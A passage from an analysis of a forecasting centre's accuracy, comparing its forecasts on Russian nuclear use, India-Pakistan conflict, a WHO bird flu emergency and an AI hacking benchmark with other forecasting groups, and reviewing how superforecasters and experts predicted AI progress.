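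The two-point gap between Samotsvety and the centre is small compared with the range of forecasts within each group. The centre's forecasters ranged from 5% to 20%. Samotsvety's seven ranged from 0.5% to 42% for the year, and the team warned that, with so few people, each person's answer had a large effect on the combined forecast.

Even a few weeks made a large difference. In *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, the Swift Centre asked its forecasters the same question again three weeks later, with the same deadline, and their forecast fell to 4%. Russia had by then mobilised more troops and attacked Ukraine's power grid, which the forecasters took as a sign that it still relied on conventional weapons. Samotsvety, which made its forecast at the start of October, added a note on 19 October calling its estimates "a bit out of date" and pointing readers to the Swift Centre's.

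No nuclear detonation, tests included, occurred anywhere between 3 October 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Manifold's *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated by end of 2023*. The centre's first forecast scores 0.008, its second 0.002, and Samotsvety's one-year forecast 0.026. These scores do not show who judged the danger best. When an event doesn't happen, the lowest percentage always gets the best score, so someone who had given 0% without thinking would have beaten all three.

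### Near-matches from 2025, and the gap on AI

Two of the centre's forecasts from 2025 come closer to having a match. Metaculus' *Will conflict between India and Pakistan result in 100 deaths* (2025) opened on 6 May, the day after the centre's article. It covered May and June and resolved "no", with a community forecast of 2% against the centre's 8.5%. The Metaculus question ran six weeks longer, which should have made its percentage higher. But it counted deaths rather than casualties, and the 2% may date from June, after the ceasefire had held for weeks, while the centre's forecasters were writing before the first strikes.

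The bird flu emergency is a better match in wording. Good Judgment Open's *Will the World Health Organization (WHO) declare a public health emergency* had the same deadline, and its crowd of 38 people finished at 7%, compared with the centre's 14%. But the centre made its forecast early in the year, when the count was 66 human cases and one death, while the crowd could keep revising its answer as the months passed without an emergency. A fair comparison would use the crowd's figure from the day of the centre's forecast.

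The centre's question about Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, is the obvious candidate for a comparison with Metaculus on AI. A matching Metaculus question would need the same 30% threshold, the same leaderboard, the same deadline of 30 August 2025 and a community forecast from April. A question about whether any model *could* solve 30% of the exercises would not match, because the centre's 39% forecast partly reflected doubts about whether the leaderboard's maintainers would update it. The Metaculus question on autonomous weapons does not match the centre's either, because it concerns their deployment rather than governments' decisions. Without a matched pair of questions, the centre cannot be ranked against Metaculus on AI. The five competition forecasts could still allow a comparison if Metaculus posted identical questions and the centre's team answered them again on the same day.

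### How other forecasters have done on AI

Other groups' results show where skilled forecasters tend to go wrong on AI, although they cannot replace results from the centre itself. The fullest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. The result has some bearing on the centre's work because its panel includes superforecasters.

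The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given chances of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI systems later achieved, while experts had given 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

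If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters average 0.77 and the experts 0.50. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. However, the three benchmarks are related, like the Ukrainian cities, because the same general improvement in language models raised all the scores. The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and forecasters who have since watched several years of rapid progress may not make the same mistake.

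Results were more mixed in a later survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, in which 421 people forecast developments in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half the questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest concerned real-world effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. The errors went in both directions. One participant expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, when the survey's final figure was $30.5 billion, but overestimated public attention to AI. The revenue error is uncertain, because the survey's starting figure for 2024 may have been too low.

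The centre's forecasters may share the tournament superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. But the Cybench forecast is poor evidence of this, because the 39% was partly a guess about how well the leaderboard would be maintained.
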